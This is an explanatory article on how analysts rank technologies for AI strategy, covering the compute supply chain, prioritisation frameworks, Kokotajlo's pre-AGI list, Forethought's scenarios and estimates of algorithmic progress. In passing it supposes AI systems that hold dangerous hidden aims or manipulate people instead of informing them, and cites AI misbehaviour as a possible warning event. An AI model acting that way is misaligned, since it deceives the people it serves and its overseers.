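# How Analysts Decide Which Technologies Matter Most for AI Strategy

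## The inputs to advanced AI and what "strategic" means

Technology prioritisation in AI strategy means deciding which technologies matter most to how fast advanced artificial intelligence develops, who builds it and how safe it is. Governments do this when they choose which industries to subsidise and which exports to block. AI companies do it when they plan what to buy, and think tanks and researchers on the long-term future do it to advise others. The candidates include chips, the machines that make chips, training data, mathematical methods and power stations. People who compare them disagree about the facts, but they also cause a good deal of confusion by using the word "strategic" to mean several different things.

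### How developers make and run a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Like nearly all modern AI, it is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. Developers train the network rather than write rules for it to follow. They run examples through it, measure the errors in its output, and use an algorithm to adjust the weights to reduce those errors.

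The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with over 100 expert contributors, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean data. In pre-training, they use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to train a model on billions or trillions of examples. This produces a base model with a broad stock of information. In post-training, people or automatic checks refine the model for use by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. This stage needs less compute (computing power) than pre-training but a lot of labour. Finally, developers add the software around the model, such as a chat window, filters and web access, to make a complete system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around models such as GPT-5. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of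 dollars.

Inference is the running of a model after training to answer requests. One copy needs far less hardware than a training run, but a popular product runs many copies at once. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a single copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips. Analysts therefore separate training compute, used to produce a model, from inference compute, used to run it. The distinction between compute that makes a model more capable and compute that serves more users has blurred since "reasoning" models arrived. These models work through intermediate steps before they answer, and they do better on hard mathematics and coding when they have more compute for those steps.

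Sources differ on whether AI development or inference uses more compute. Sastry and colleagues write that inference uses most of it. They cite Google's figure of 60% of its machine-learning energy use in 2019 to 2021, and estimates of 80 to 90% from Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business. Bengio and colleagues write that research and development makes up the bulk of AI companies' compute spending. The two claims probably describe different sets of machines. The older figures cover big technology companies that run search, translation and voice recognition for billions of people, while the newer claim concerns companies that constantly run experiments to build their next model. The first effects of a chip shortage would therefore depend on which companies were short of chips.

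### The AI triad and the people who work it

In a 2020 paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Ben Buchanan described machine learning in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." He called the three inputs (data, algorithms and compute) the AI triad. Computer scientists had long divided the subject this way, and Buchanan wanted to give policymakers the same framework.

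His worked example is GPT-3, a text generator that OpenAI trained. The engineers assembled almost a trillion words of data and filtered them to around 540 gigabytes of human writing. The algorithm had around 175 billion adjustable parameters and learned to predict the next word in a sentence. The compute came from high-performance machines that ran for days. Some of the resulting text struck 88% of readers as convincingly human.

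Data is the raw material, and its quality and amount both matter. Algorithms are the procedures, meaning the design of the network and the method for training it. A better algorithm gets more capability from the same data and compute. Compute carries out the procedures, and analysts count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

The triad leaves out people, though every part of it depends on them. Sastry and colleagues add "talent" as a further input, using the transformer, the network design behind most leading models today, to show why it belongs. The transformer's inventors, who introduced it in a 2017 paper, had about as much data and compute as other researchers but contributed a new idea. Talent is also the hardest input to count, so a ranking that relies on measurable quantities will tend to leave it out.

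For a sense of scale, Bengio and colleagues give these growth rates:

| Input | Recent growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of the most compute-intensive models | about 5 times |
| Size of training datasets | about 2.5 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 2 to 6 times |

Efficiency here means that a developer can reach the same performance a year later with between a half and a sixth of the compute. The difference compounds, so over five years a yearly factor of 2 gives 32, while a factor of 6 gives 7,776. Bengio and colleagues write in one place that the largest runs could grow 125-fold by 2030 without meeting hard limits, and in another that the trend would bring roughly 3,000 times today's compute. Fivefold yearly growth yields 125 after three years and 3,125 after five, so both figures are consistent with the same rate over different periods, and quoting either accurately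 requires knowing its starting date.

Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, reports that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year and that AI chips' performance per dollar is rising 49% a year. Multiplied together, these give about 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in compute, although the chip figure covers only the years since 2023. The dashboard also reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. The compute used in the largest training runs has therefore grown faster than the supply of new chips. This can continue only while those runs get longer or use a larger share of all existing chips.

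### What "compute" consists of

In the triad, compute is a single input, but a chain of industries produces it, and most arguments about strategy concern a particular industry in that chain.

The first step is chip design, in which engineers lay out circuits suited to the arithmetic of neural networks. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) names Nvidia as the leading designer, alongside AMD and Broadcom. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines then use light of very short wavelength to print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines, and Sastry and colleagues write that the technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Fabrication, the factory process that includes this printing step, turns silicon wafers into logic dies, which do the calculating. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC of Taiwan has about 90% of the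 world's capacity to make advanced logic dies.

A logic die is idle whenever it waits for data. High-bandwidth memory reduces this idle time by stacking several memory chips and placing them beside the logic. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce it, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Packaging joins logic and memory into one unit on a thin layer of silicon wiring, and TSMC does most of this too. Packaging used to be a low-technology last step, but according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), it now determines how fast data moves, how much power the unit draws, how hot it gets and how many finished units work.

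Data centres house the chips, connect them and cool them. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known one, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Electricity runs the chips and the cooling, and the largest sites now approach a gigawatt, roughly what a million US homes use. ARI's *The Weakest Link*, a think-tank paper on competition between the United States and China, treats energy as a limit on how fast and how far AI can scale. It judges that the United States leads in data-centre energy capacity for now and that China may be better placed in the long run.

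The cost of a link in the supply chain is a poor guide to how much depends on it. Epoch AI estimates that memory accounted for 63% of spending on AI chip components at the end of 2025, and logic dies for only 13 or 14%, even though a chip can't be made without a logic die.

### Three meanings of "strategically relevant"

Somebody might call the transformer, ASML's machines and a gigawatt of spare electricity all "strategic" and mean something different each time.

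One meaning is contribution: more of the technology, or a better version of it, makes AI systems more capable. Compute clearly qualifies, since researchers have found that a basic measure of model performance improves smoothly as training compute grows. Another meaning is leverage. A technology gives leverage if whoever controls it can deny it to others, or can extract something from them by threatening to, and this depends on who supplies it and how soon buyers could find a replacement. The remaining meaning concerns decisions. Some technologies matter because their arrival would change what a sensible strategist ought to do, whether or not they improve AI or put anybody in a position to make threats. (International-relations scholars also have a narrower concept, the "strategic asset", which turns on rivalry between states and on whether private firms will handle the thing well by themselves.)

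The transformer meets the test of contribution about as well as anything could, but it fails the test of leverage because its inventors published it and anyone can easily copy a published method. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Putting the transformer on an export-control list today would achieve nothing. Some newer methods are unpublished, and OpenAI disclosed far less about GPT-4 than it had about GPT-2. A company can withhold a secret technique, at least until somebody steals it or works it out independently.

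Gallium is the reverse case. China produces nearly all of this metal, a trace by-product of aluminium ores. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper on supply chains, Akimitsu (2026) scores each layer of the AI industry on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which sums the squares of the suppliers' market shares and reaches 10,000 when there is only one supplier. Gallium production scores near 9,800, counting each country as one supplier, and the use of frontier models scores near 1,150, counting by company. More gallium would not make any model better, and even a steep rise in its price would barely raise the price of the finished product, because so little of the cost is gallium. Akimitsu sees the danger as a cut-off in supply. It is less clear how long this leverage would last, since on Akimitsu's evidence the concentration comes from the location of refineries and not from geology, and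 other countries can build their own.

Decentralised training, which spreads one training run over many sites instead of a single giant data centre, is an example of a technology that matters mainly through its effect on decisions. It would weaken every policy that relies on large data centres being easy to find, a problem that Sastry and colleagues concede for their own proposals. It would do this even if it made the best models no better and gave no supplier leverage over anyone. Bengio and colleagues report that decentralised methods, together with techniques for training small models on the output of large ones, have already made many AI projects less dependent on big central facilities. That finding does not show the same change in the largest training runs, so a strategist who cares only about those runs has reason to watch this technology but not yet to change plans.

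Published work often mixes these meanings. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, describes computing power, data, chip manufacturing, energy, cloud capacity and talent as "highly concentrated and increasingly strategic inputs". All six contribute to AI, but not all of them come from a handful of suppliers. Sastry and colleagues rate supply concentration as high for compute, medium for talent and low for data. A government that took the phrase literally might try to restrict access to data the way it can restrict access to lithography machines, and it would mostly fail.

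### Who makes the judgements, and what follows from them

Governments have the largest budgets and can impose bans. The United States and the European Union each put about $50 billion into semiconductor manufacturing through their CHIPS Acts, according to Sastry and colleagues. In October 2022 the US government barred sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI, and of advanced equipment and software for making such chips. A year later an executive order required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The subsidies and the export ban rest on a judgement about leverage, while the reporting rule rests on one about contribution, since it uses the amount of compute as a rough sign of what a model can do.

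Think tanks supply many of the arguments behind such choices, often by pointing to an input that officials have overlooked. In CSET's *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, Buchanan complained that policymakers focused heavily on data and algorithms and often neglected computing power. Others have criticised how officials choose. Mark Esper, a former US defense secretary, said of the Pentagon's technology priorities that "different people put different things at number one". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2020) called this the problem, because a strategy that changes every time leaders change undermines long-term investment. It asked for a transparent framework that bases priorities on stated reasons instead of personal preference.

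Companies spend their own money on what they judge to be strategic. Memory has been so scarce that major customers have reportedly offered to finance SK Hynix's new production lines and the EUV machines for them, according to Epoch AI. Developers also have to decide what to guard. A finished model's weights are a file, and a thief who copies it gets the product of a very expensive training run and can run the model on far fewer chips than the training took. A company that regards its weights as a source of leverage will therefore spend heavily on security.

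Researchers who worry about catastrophic risk look at the same supply chain for a different purpose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that states monitor the production of high-bandwidth memory, the fabrication of logic dies and later steps such as packaging, along with key inputs such as EUV machines. Its rationale is that few companies do this work and a secret copy of the chain would be hard to build, although it acknowledges that China already has an emerging supply chain of its own. Research funders may instead judge what is strategic by its effect on safety, and Sastry and colleagues discuss steering compute towards beneficial and defensive uses of AI as one option.

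Nearly everyone ranks EUV lithography near the top of their list. US officials restrict it to hold back one rival, the 2025 proposal would have it monitored in every country that signed, and the memory buyers are offering to pay for more of it.

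## Stating the question and listing the candidates

Analysts would select EUV lithography for almost any purpose, but for most technologies the choice depends on the purpose. Harding and Ghoorhoo (2023), in *Seven Critical Technologies for Winning the Next War*, chose seven priorities for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They left out microelectronics, six months after the US government had barred sales of advanced AI chips to China. Both judgements can be right, because the officials behind the ban were looking for technologies a rival could not replace, while CSIS was looking for those where extra government effort would matter most in a future war.

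### Four choices that come first

Before naming any technologies, an analyst has to decide whose strategy the list serves, what that party wants to achieve, how many years ahead to look, and how finely to divide the field.

An official in a state that faces a rival, a developer, and an analyst concerned with catastrophic risk would all list high-bandwidth memory, but for different reasons. The official wants to know whether the rival can get it, and may accept slow progress at home so long as progress abroad is slower. The developer mostly needs the memory delivered this year. The risk analyst sees that most of it comes from three companies, so inspectors could count what leaves their factories. The three would disagree about interpretability tools, which are methods for working out what goes on inside a model. The risk analyst would put these near the top, while the official has little reason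 to list them if relative power is the only concern.

Even two governments in the same rivalry can pursue different ends. According to *The Determining Elements of the New Great Power Competition* (2024), the United States treats the contest mainly as a matter of national security and includes military technologies in its official list. China treats technology as a route to economic leadership. Its strategic documents omit military applications and give prominence to fields such as genetic editing and synthetic biology. (What a government leaves out of a published document may still matter to it a great deal.)

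The choice of period favours some candidates over others. A two-year horizon favours things already in production, such as memory, while a twenty-year horizon leaves room for hardware that hardly anyone uses today. Harding and Ghoorhoo looked ten years ahead. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy group concerned with competition against China, wrote the questions in *The National Platform Machine* (2023) for the years 2025 to 2030. In *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (2020), Kokotajlo set no date and collected changes that might come before advanced artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the tasks people do.

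The level of detail in a list of technologies can change which country appears to be ahead. CSIS's *Tech Edge* (2026) reports that the United States controls 90% of the market for AI accelerators, the chips specialised for AI. SCSP wrote in 2023 that Asia produces 100% of advanced chips. Both figures can be right because the first measures sales by the companies that design and sell the chips, and the second measures where the chips are made. Further up the supply chain, two of the three main memory makers are South Korean and the only maker of EUV machines is Dutch. "Who leads in semiconductors?" therefore has at least four answers. An entry is at a workable level of detail if it has a single set of suppliers and somebody could name an action to take about it. "Semiconductors" is too broad to meet that test, and listing every chemical in a chip factory would be too detailed, though a chemical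 that turned out to be very hard to replace could merit its own entry.

### SCSP's three groups of questions

SCSP's *Harnessing the New Geometry of Innovation* starts from the complaint that the United States nearly missed the importance of microelectronics, 5G and AI because nobody in government had the job of spotting strategic technologies. It proposes a framework of 21 questions for officials to ask about any candidate technology, seven in each of three groups.

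The questions about the technology itself include whether it could upend existing ways of doing things, whether it is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and whether its mere existence would change the military balance. Another is whether scarce inputs or network effects would lock in the lead of the first country to succeed. The questions about rivals are whether they are ahead or trying hard to get ahead, whether their economic and political systems favour the technology, and how they would react to an American lead. The domestic questions are whether American companies are already producing enough of an advantage on their own, how mature the technology is, what expertise allies have, and which obstacles the government could remove.

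High-bandwidth memory does badly on most of the technology questions. It is not general-purpose and having it does not win wars, but it does score well on lock-in. On the domestic questions, an American official would find that allied companies hold much of the expertise and that customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines. These answers support protecting an alliance more than providing a subsidy, which is more useful to know than that memory is strategic.

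SCSP does not turn the answers into a score. It tells policymakers not to expect any particular set of answers, or any threshold, to settle the decision, and leaves them to judge according to the circumstances. This is partly an evasion, because two officials could give identical answers, reach opposite decisions and both claim to have followed the framework. But counting yeses would be worse. EUV machines, which nearly everyone agrees are important, would earn a clear yes on perhaps two of the seven technology questions, fewer than a mediocre technology with modest strengths in many areas.

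SCSP has kept to this position in its later Tech Scorecard, which measures whether the United States or China is ahead in a technology. Analysts rate both countries from 1 to 5 on a set of metrics, weight each metric by importance, and combine the ratings into scores for innovation, industrial capacity, markets, talent and government leverage. SCSP gives no overall score because combining the categories would require assuming how much each one matters. It refers back to the 2022 framework for how to choose which technologies to score.

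### Ways of finding candidates

Questions need something to work on, and analysts have several ways of filling the first draft of a list.

The simplest way to list candidates is to split an AI system into its inputs. Each part of the AI triad can be split further, such as compute into logic dies, memory, packaging and electricity. The analyst then traces each part upstream by asking what its makers must buy. CSIS sorts technologies into types that suit this exercise. AI and advanced chips are "stack" technologies, jet engines and lithography are "precision" technologies, machine tools are "production" technologies, and rare earths, batteries and steel form the "base". The base supports the rest, and China processes 90% of the world's rare earths. This method is thorough, but it can identify only what current systems use.

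Analysts can look further ahead with a technology tree, a diagram in which each technology points to those it makes possible. A technology with many arrows leaving it deserves attention. Analysts can also start from a goal and work out what must exist first, a method called backcasting. SCSP recommends charting pathways in either direction, and cites trees that the Foresight Institute, a non-profit group, has made for fields including computing and neurotechnology. For example, doubling the electricity available to American data centres by 2030 would require power stations and grid connections, which in turn require permits and skilled workers. CSIS asks for enforceable deadlines on infrastructure permits and for more training of electricians and technicians. As in this example, backcasting often identifies needs that are not technologies. Its weakness is that the analyst has to know which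 steps lead to the goal, and nobody knows them for something like AGI.

Horizon scanning starts without a set goal and looks for early signs of anything new in research, start-ups or investment. SCSP observes that investment banks, universities, think tanks and venture capital funds already do this separately, and wants one central body to connect them in a network. The network would also include start-ups working on difficult technologies outside the government's usual contacts. A scan produces far more candidates than anyone can study, so its value depends on how they are then filtered.

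Expert panels can both suggest candidate technologies and narrow the list. *Securing America's Future*, from the National Network for Critical Technology Assessment (NNCTA), used surveys of experts and the public to find what was holding back commercial use and access, along with econometrics and scenario models. Experts know things that aren't in any database, but some have products to sell. One of the experts listed in the CSIS project, who also reviewed a draft, was director of government affairs at PsiQuantum, a quantum-computing company, and quantum technology ended up in the top group. That doesn't show that she tilted the result, since the experts didn't represent their employers and also included officials and investors in other fields. But it is a reason to publish the participants' names, as CSIS did for those who agreed.

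Scenarios test candidates against imagined futures. A committee of the US National Academies instead worked from the adversary's point of view. It first asked which American capabilities, if threatened, would endanger US military pre-eminence, and then broke down the functions an adversary would need to threaten them. This approach includes cheap threats that a search for advanced technology would miss. The committee's example is the improvised explosive device, a homemade bomb that insurgents used in Iraq.

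### How CSIS cut thirty technologies to seven

Harding and Ghoorhoo combined most of these methods. They read the literature on future war and earlier lists of technologies, interviewed experts from government, industry and venture capital, and held a roundtable. They also sketched a "slow smolder" conflict, in which China wears down Taiwan's will through political and economic pressure, and a "hot blast", in which China tries to win before allies can arrive. They used these scenarios to identify the capabilities the United States would need, and then the technologies those capabilities would require. They acknowledge that forecasts of war have a poor record, citing former defense secretary Robert Gates's remark that the United States had never correctly predicted its next war since Vietnam.

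The experts agreed easily on 30 or more technologies that needed to advance, but had trouble narrowing the list. To force a choice, the researchers gave each participant an imaginary billion dollars to spend on one project. AI and machine learning won a plurality of the votes, while uniformed participants favoured communications networks that repair themselves. Five of the nine kinds of answer were not technologies: rebuilding the procurement system, fixing the supply chain, arming Taiwan, improving school science teaching and electing politicians who would take risks.

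Harding and Ghoorhoo chose their final list by asking how much difference a technology would make to national security in the next decade, how much it needed government support to reach the market, and whether the armed forces and intelligence agencies could absorb it. They made bioengineering, secure communications and quantum technology "sprint" priorities, which the government should push. Space-based sensors, batteries, robotics and AI became "follow" priorities, where private money was already plentiful and the government mainly needed to adapt the results.

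So AI, the most popular use of the billion dollars, went into the group that needed less of a push. The same reasoning put microelectronics "below the line", among six technologies that nearly made the list. Harding and Ghoorhoo call microelectronics foundational but say they left it out because commercial work was strong and military users could adopt the results fairly easily. The CSIS list therefore shows where an additional government dollar would do the most for one buyer. It includes batteries and leaves out chips, but that doesn't mean batteries are more important.

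### Kokotajlo's list of changes before advanced AI

Daniel Kokotajlo began his 2020 list as a project for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. He worried that people who reason about AGI tend to imagine it arriving in a world like the present one. One way to avoid this is to use abstract reasoning that holds in any world. Kokotajlo's approach was to collect specific changes that might happen before AGI and test plans against them.

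He gathered ideas by brainstorming, asking others, and reading existing lists, among them Wikipedia's list of emerging technologies and the projects of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He kept whatever seemed plausible and probably relevant to AI safety or policy, erring on the side of inclusion, and warned that his judgements were guesses. The result has 47 entries in six groups:

| Group | Entries | Examples |
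|---|---|---|
| Inputs to AI | 8 | better chips, stagnation in chips, concentration of manufacturing |
| Technical tools | 7 | prediction tools, interpretability tools |
| Human effectiveness | 8 | worse public reasoning, economic collapse |
| Attitudes toward AGI | 5 | more investment, a warning accident |
| Precursors to AGI | 8 | brain scanning, AGI that is slow or expensive |
| Shifts in the balance of power | 11 | theft of research, large war |

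Many of these are events rather than technologies, which suits his purpose because a war could spoil a plan as thoroughly as an invention could. He also labeled each entry with what it might affect, such as how soon AGI arrives, how hard AGI is to make safe, and how easily governments and companies can coordinate. The labels do little to distinguish the entries, because 40 of the 47 have the policy label.

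Kokotajlo and Asya Bergal added a button that generates a random future. The user gives each entry a probability, and the program draws the ones that occur. Kokotajlo concluded that his probabilities were probably too high, because the futures were too crazy. Someone who gives every entry a 20% probability will get more than nine upheavals in an average future. Kokotajlo also warned that the program treats entries as independent. With 50% on dramatic improvement in chips and 30% on stagnation, 15% of futures contain both. His partial fix was to generate five years at a time and revise the probabilities after each step.

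Some entries can now be checked against six years of events. Kokotajlo's threshold for "dramatically improved computing hardware" was Moore's Law, the old trend of the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years, or growing 41% a year. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023, so on price the improvement entry came true and the stagnation entry did not. The gains came with two of the less exotic routes among the nine he named, specialising chips for AI and putting memory closer to the processor. Three others, optical computing, carbon nanotubes and quantum computing, are not part of the supply chain that produces today's leading AI chips.

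His entry on manufacturing proved the most accurate. He wrote that production might keep concentrating, and that one country or a few could then restrict AI research by controlling hardware. TSMC's hold on advanced logic dies and the American export ban of 2022 match both parts. His entry on investment also came true, with training costs rising 3.5-fold a year.

Others came true in an unexpected form or not at all. Kokotajlo expected "narrow AI" for language and noted that software that autocompletes code could multiply programmers' productivity. Language and coding tools arrived, but as abilities of general-purpose models, so the entry mattered more than its label suggested. He imagined a resource glut, a dramatic fall in the price of energy, materials or labour, but AI companies have instead run into a shortage of memory. He thought a new national centre of AI research might appear or one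 of the two leaders might drop out. The United States and China are both still producing notable models, 40 and 15 respectively by CSIS's count.

Some entries are hard to check. Whether the war in Ukraine counts as the "large war" depends on how large a war Kokotajlo meant, and he did not specify who would have to find an example of AI misbehaviour "convincing". He said himself that the criteria were ambiguous.

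The most serious fault is that the group called "Inputs to AI" has no entry for data or algorithms, two of the three parts of the triad. A commenter pointed out that better algorithms might cut the compute and data needed by orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo agreed to add them, and explained that he had left out new insights because they seemed too closely tied to the question of when AGI would come. Analysts can leave out a factor because it is so central to the subject that they treat it as background.

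### Which transformation comes first

Kokotajlo's list has no order. Its successor in spirit, *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), is entirely about order. The paper comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and argues that AI could transform the economy, science, public reasoning or the balance of power before it produces anything like superintelligence. Whichever happens first will change who holds power and what tools they have, and so change what is worth doing about the rest. Only people alive before the first change can shape it, whereas many more people, and probably AI systems, will be working on the later ones. The paper concludes that learning the likely order should alter priorities now.

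Three imagined paths show the difference it makes:

- **Silent intelligence explosion.** AI has modest effects until a breakthrough lets AI systems improve AI very rapidly. Superintelligence arrives in a world much like today's, and the best preparations are automated safety research and plans for a coordinated slowdown.
- **Turbocharged economy.** Capable AI workers spread through many industries first. By the time of AGI different people may be in charge, so legal rules for AI agents and a healthy balance of power deserve early work.
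- **Epistemics first.** AI changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. Ambitious agreements may become possible, provided that the systems inform people more than they manipulate them.

Forethought considers the objection that AGI matters most and that other technologies are a distraction. It grants that the objection works if AGI comes too fast for anything else to spread, or if people today have unusual influence in exactly that case. It finds neither possibility convincing, because technology seldom advances in large jumps and present systems already seem close to powering other transformations.

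The disagreement is about whether a technology would spread before AGI arrives. If a decision-making tool takes five years to spread through governments and AGI is two years away, the tool won't help anyone prepare for AGI, however good it is. If AGI is fifteen years away, the tool could change everything that follows. The rarity of large jumps is decent evidence in general, but weak evidence about a gap of two or three years. Forethought suggests comparing candidates by the technical advances they need, the investment behind them, how long they would take to spread, whether one implies another, and whether funders could deliberately speed one up. *The first type of transformative AI*, a forum post introducing the article, concedes that such predictions will be wrong in various ways, but argues that it would be much worse to assume AGI will arrive in a world otherwise like today's.

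The candidates include applications of AI as well as its inputs. Kokotajlo's 2020 list included tools for prediction and tools for coordination, two applications that Forethought's argument favours.

### Where lists go wrong

Lists of important technologies often draw on earlier lists. Harding and Ghoorhoo reviewed earlier lists, Kokotajlo drew on Wikipedia's, and one of SCSP's domestic questions is whether the government has already listed the technology. When a technology appears on five lists, the later ones may have inherited it from the earlier ones, in which case five appearances are not much better evidence of its importance than one. Some of the evidence behind the lists also reflects fashion. Kokotajlo's notes on wafer-scale chips (single chips the size of a whole silicon wafer) quote Cerebras, which sells them, and those on optical computing quote a start-up developing it. CSIS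 put quantum technology in its top group although the quantum experts it consulted had low confidence in their own forecast of a useful machine within a decade. CSIS had other reasons, including quantum sensors, so the ranking is not evidence that quantum computers will soon train AI models.

Another mistake is to list a category that is too broad to act on. Harding and Ghoorhoo sorted uses into foundational, strategic and tactical, and put AI in all three. An official told to prioritize "AI" still has to find out whether to buy chips, hire engineers or write testing rules. "Compute" is also too broad to help a developer, since it could mean anything from a shortage of stacked memory to a delayed grid connection.

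Lists also tend to stop at the finished product. The seven CSIS priorities include high-performance batteries but not the processing of battery minerals. By 2026, CSIS was warning that without secure mineral supplies, the United States could lose an advantage in chip design if it were cut off. Upstream materials are easy to miss because they are cheap and unglamorous, and because experts on AI panels seldom know anyone who refines metals.

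### A worked list

Suppose a foundation concerned with catastrophic risk wants to know which technologies to watch until 2031. It will include an entry if a change in that technology would alter its plans, and it wants entries specific enough for a single grant or policy to address. A first draft could look like this:

| Candidate | Way of finding it | Reason to list it |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | tracing the supply chain | one supplier |
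| Logic-die fabrication | splitting compute | one company has about 90% of advanced capacity |
| High-bandwidth memory | splitting compute | scarce, with three main suppliers |
| Rare-earth processing | tracing the supply chain | China does 90% of it |
| Electricity at data-centre sites | backcasting from larger sites | the largest sites approach a gigawatt |
| Unpublished training methods | splitting the triad | more capability from the same chips |
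| Expert feedback for post-training | splitting the triad | needs skilled labour more than chips |
| Decentralised training | technology tree | would make large runs harder to find |
| AI that automates AI research | scenarios | could speed up most other entries |
| Interpretability tools | asking what safety requires | could reveal dangerous aims in a model |
| Neuromorphic hardware | horizon scanning | could cut the energy AI needs |

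Electricity is usually a minor cost, but it deserves its own entry because a company without a grid connection cannot run its chips at any price. The entry says "at data-centre sites" because spare power in another region doesn't help. In 2020 Kokotajlo guessed that energy, raw materials and unskilled labour together made up less than half the cost of computing, relying on an unofficial analysis that put hardware at 57% of the cost of running a data centre. He concluded that cheap energy would have little direct effect on the price of computing, which may well be right.

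AI that automates research doesn't fit into any single part of the triad, because it uses compute, would improve algorithms, and would substitute for talent. Kokotajlo made research tools the first entry on his list, and the silent intelligence explosion in Forethought's scenarios depends on them. Unlike an extra memory factory, which adds a fixed amount of memory each year, automated research could raise the rate at which methods improve year after year. The foundation would want to divide this entry, because software that writes code and software that chooses which experiments to run could arrive years apart.

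Neuromorphic hardware, which imitates the brain's neurons in silicon, has the weakest claim to a place on the list. The best-known example in Kokotajlo's notes is TrueNorth, a chip the size of a postage stamp with a million artificial neurons. As of 2020, it could run trained networks on a tiny fraction of a standard processor's power, and a trade magazine he cited expected such chips either to be adopted for deep learning or to fade into obscurity. The foundation could leave neuromorphic hardware off a list covering the next two years, but it belongs on one that runs to 2031 because its success would affect the other entries. If such chips cut the energy for each calculation tenfold, a site drawing a tenth of a gigawatt could do the work of a one-gigawatt site today, and inspectors would have a much harder time finding it.

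## Measuring how much each input contributes to AI progress

Analysts use growth accounting, a method from economics, to try to work out which technologies have done most to make AI more capable. Economists measure how fast output grows, subtract the part that extra machines and workers can explain, and call the rest productivity growth. Similarly, AI analysts subtract the part of progress that extra compute can explain and call the rest algorithmic progress. That remainder also includes the effects of anything they fail to measure, which causes much of the disagreement about the results.

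### Effective compute

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is a measure of how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a scaling law, a formula that relates loss to the size of a training run:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the errors from having a finite model and finite data. Researchers find the constants by fitting the formula to real training runs. If a were 0.5, for example, quadrupling the parameters would halve the middle term and leave the data term unchanged. A developer with more compute therefore does best to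 increase both parameters and training tokens.

Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, so training compute is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 10 billion parameters that trains on 200 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP.

A better method reaches the same loss with fewer parameters (N) or training tokens (D). Effective compute expresses that saving in units of compute by multiplying physical compute by the efficiency gain since a base year. If methods have become three times as efficient since 2024, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP today counts as 3 × 10²⁴ in 2024 terms. Ho and colleagues build this into the scaling law by assuming that the value of each parameter and each token grows exponentially at a constant rate. Compute depends on the number of parameters multiplied by the number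 of tokens, so the two growth rates add. If parameter efficiency doubled every 24 months and data efficiency every 12, effective compute would double every 8.

### Dividing the growth between compute and algorithms

Suppose training compute grows 5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold. Effective compute then grows 15-fold. Analysts use logarithms to divide this growth between the two inputs, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The natural logarithm of 5 is 1.61 and that of 3 is 1.10, for a total of 2.71. Compute's share is 1.61/2.71, or 59%.

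If algorithmic efficiency grows only 2-fold a year, compute's share rises to 70%. If it grows 6-fold, compute's share falls to 47% and algorithms become the larger contributor. Bengio and colleagues gave 2- to 6-fold as the range, so we can't tell from their figures which input contributes more.

Ho and colleagues applied the same calculation to the past. They estimate that physical training compute grew about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023, while better algorithms contributed another factor of 22,000. Multiplying the two gives a factor of 22 billion, and compute accounts for 58% of its logarithm. The 22,000 figure is extrapolated from a yearly rate, and Ho and colleagues point out that they never directly observe a gain of even 10,000 in their data.

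They also measured contributions to performance instead of effective compute, using Shapley values, a technique from game theory. The analyst adds the improvements in every possible order, records how much each one reduces the prediction error, and averages the results for each improvement. Between a 2012 network and GPT-3, this method attributes 81% of the improvement to larger models and more data, and 19% to greater efficiency. Compute's share of progress over roughly the same period is therefore 58% or 81%, depending on whether the analyst counts multiples of compute or reductions in error.

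### Estimates from models of different dates

The most direct way to estimate algorithmic progress is to pick a level of performance and track how the minimum compute needed to reach it has fallen. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later model that used the same training compute. The later model does substantially better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which implies that efficiency improved by a factor of 2 to 5 per year.

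Researchers first used such methods on image recognition. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that better algorithms doubled effective compute about every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.6 to 25.4 months. Such estimates depend partly on the level of performance chosen as the target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* notes that algorithms look unimportant when the target is easy, because early models could have reached it with slightly more compute. When the target is hard, algorithms seem to explain almost all the progress, because early models might have needed enormous amounts of compute to reach it.

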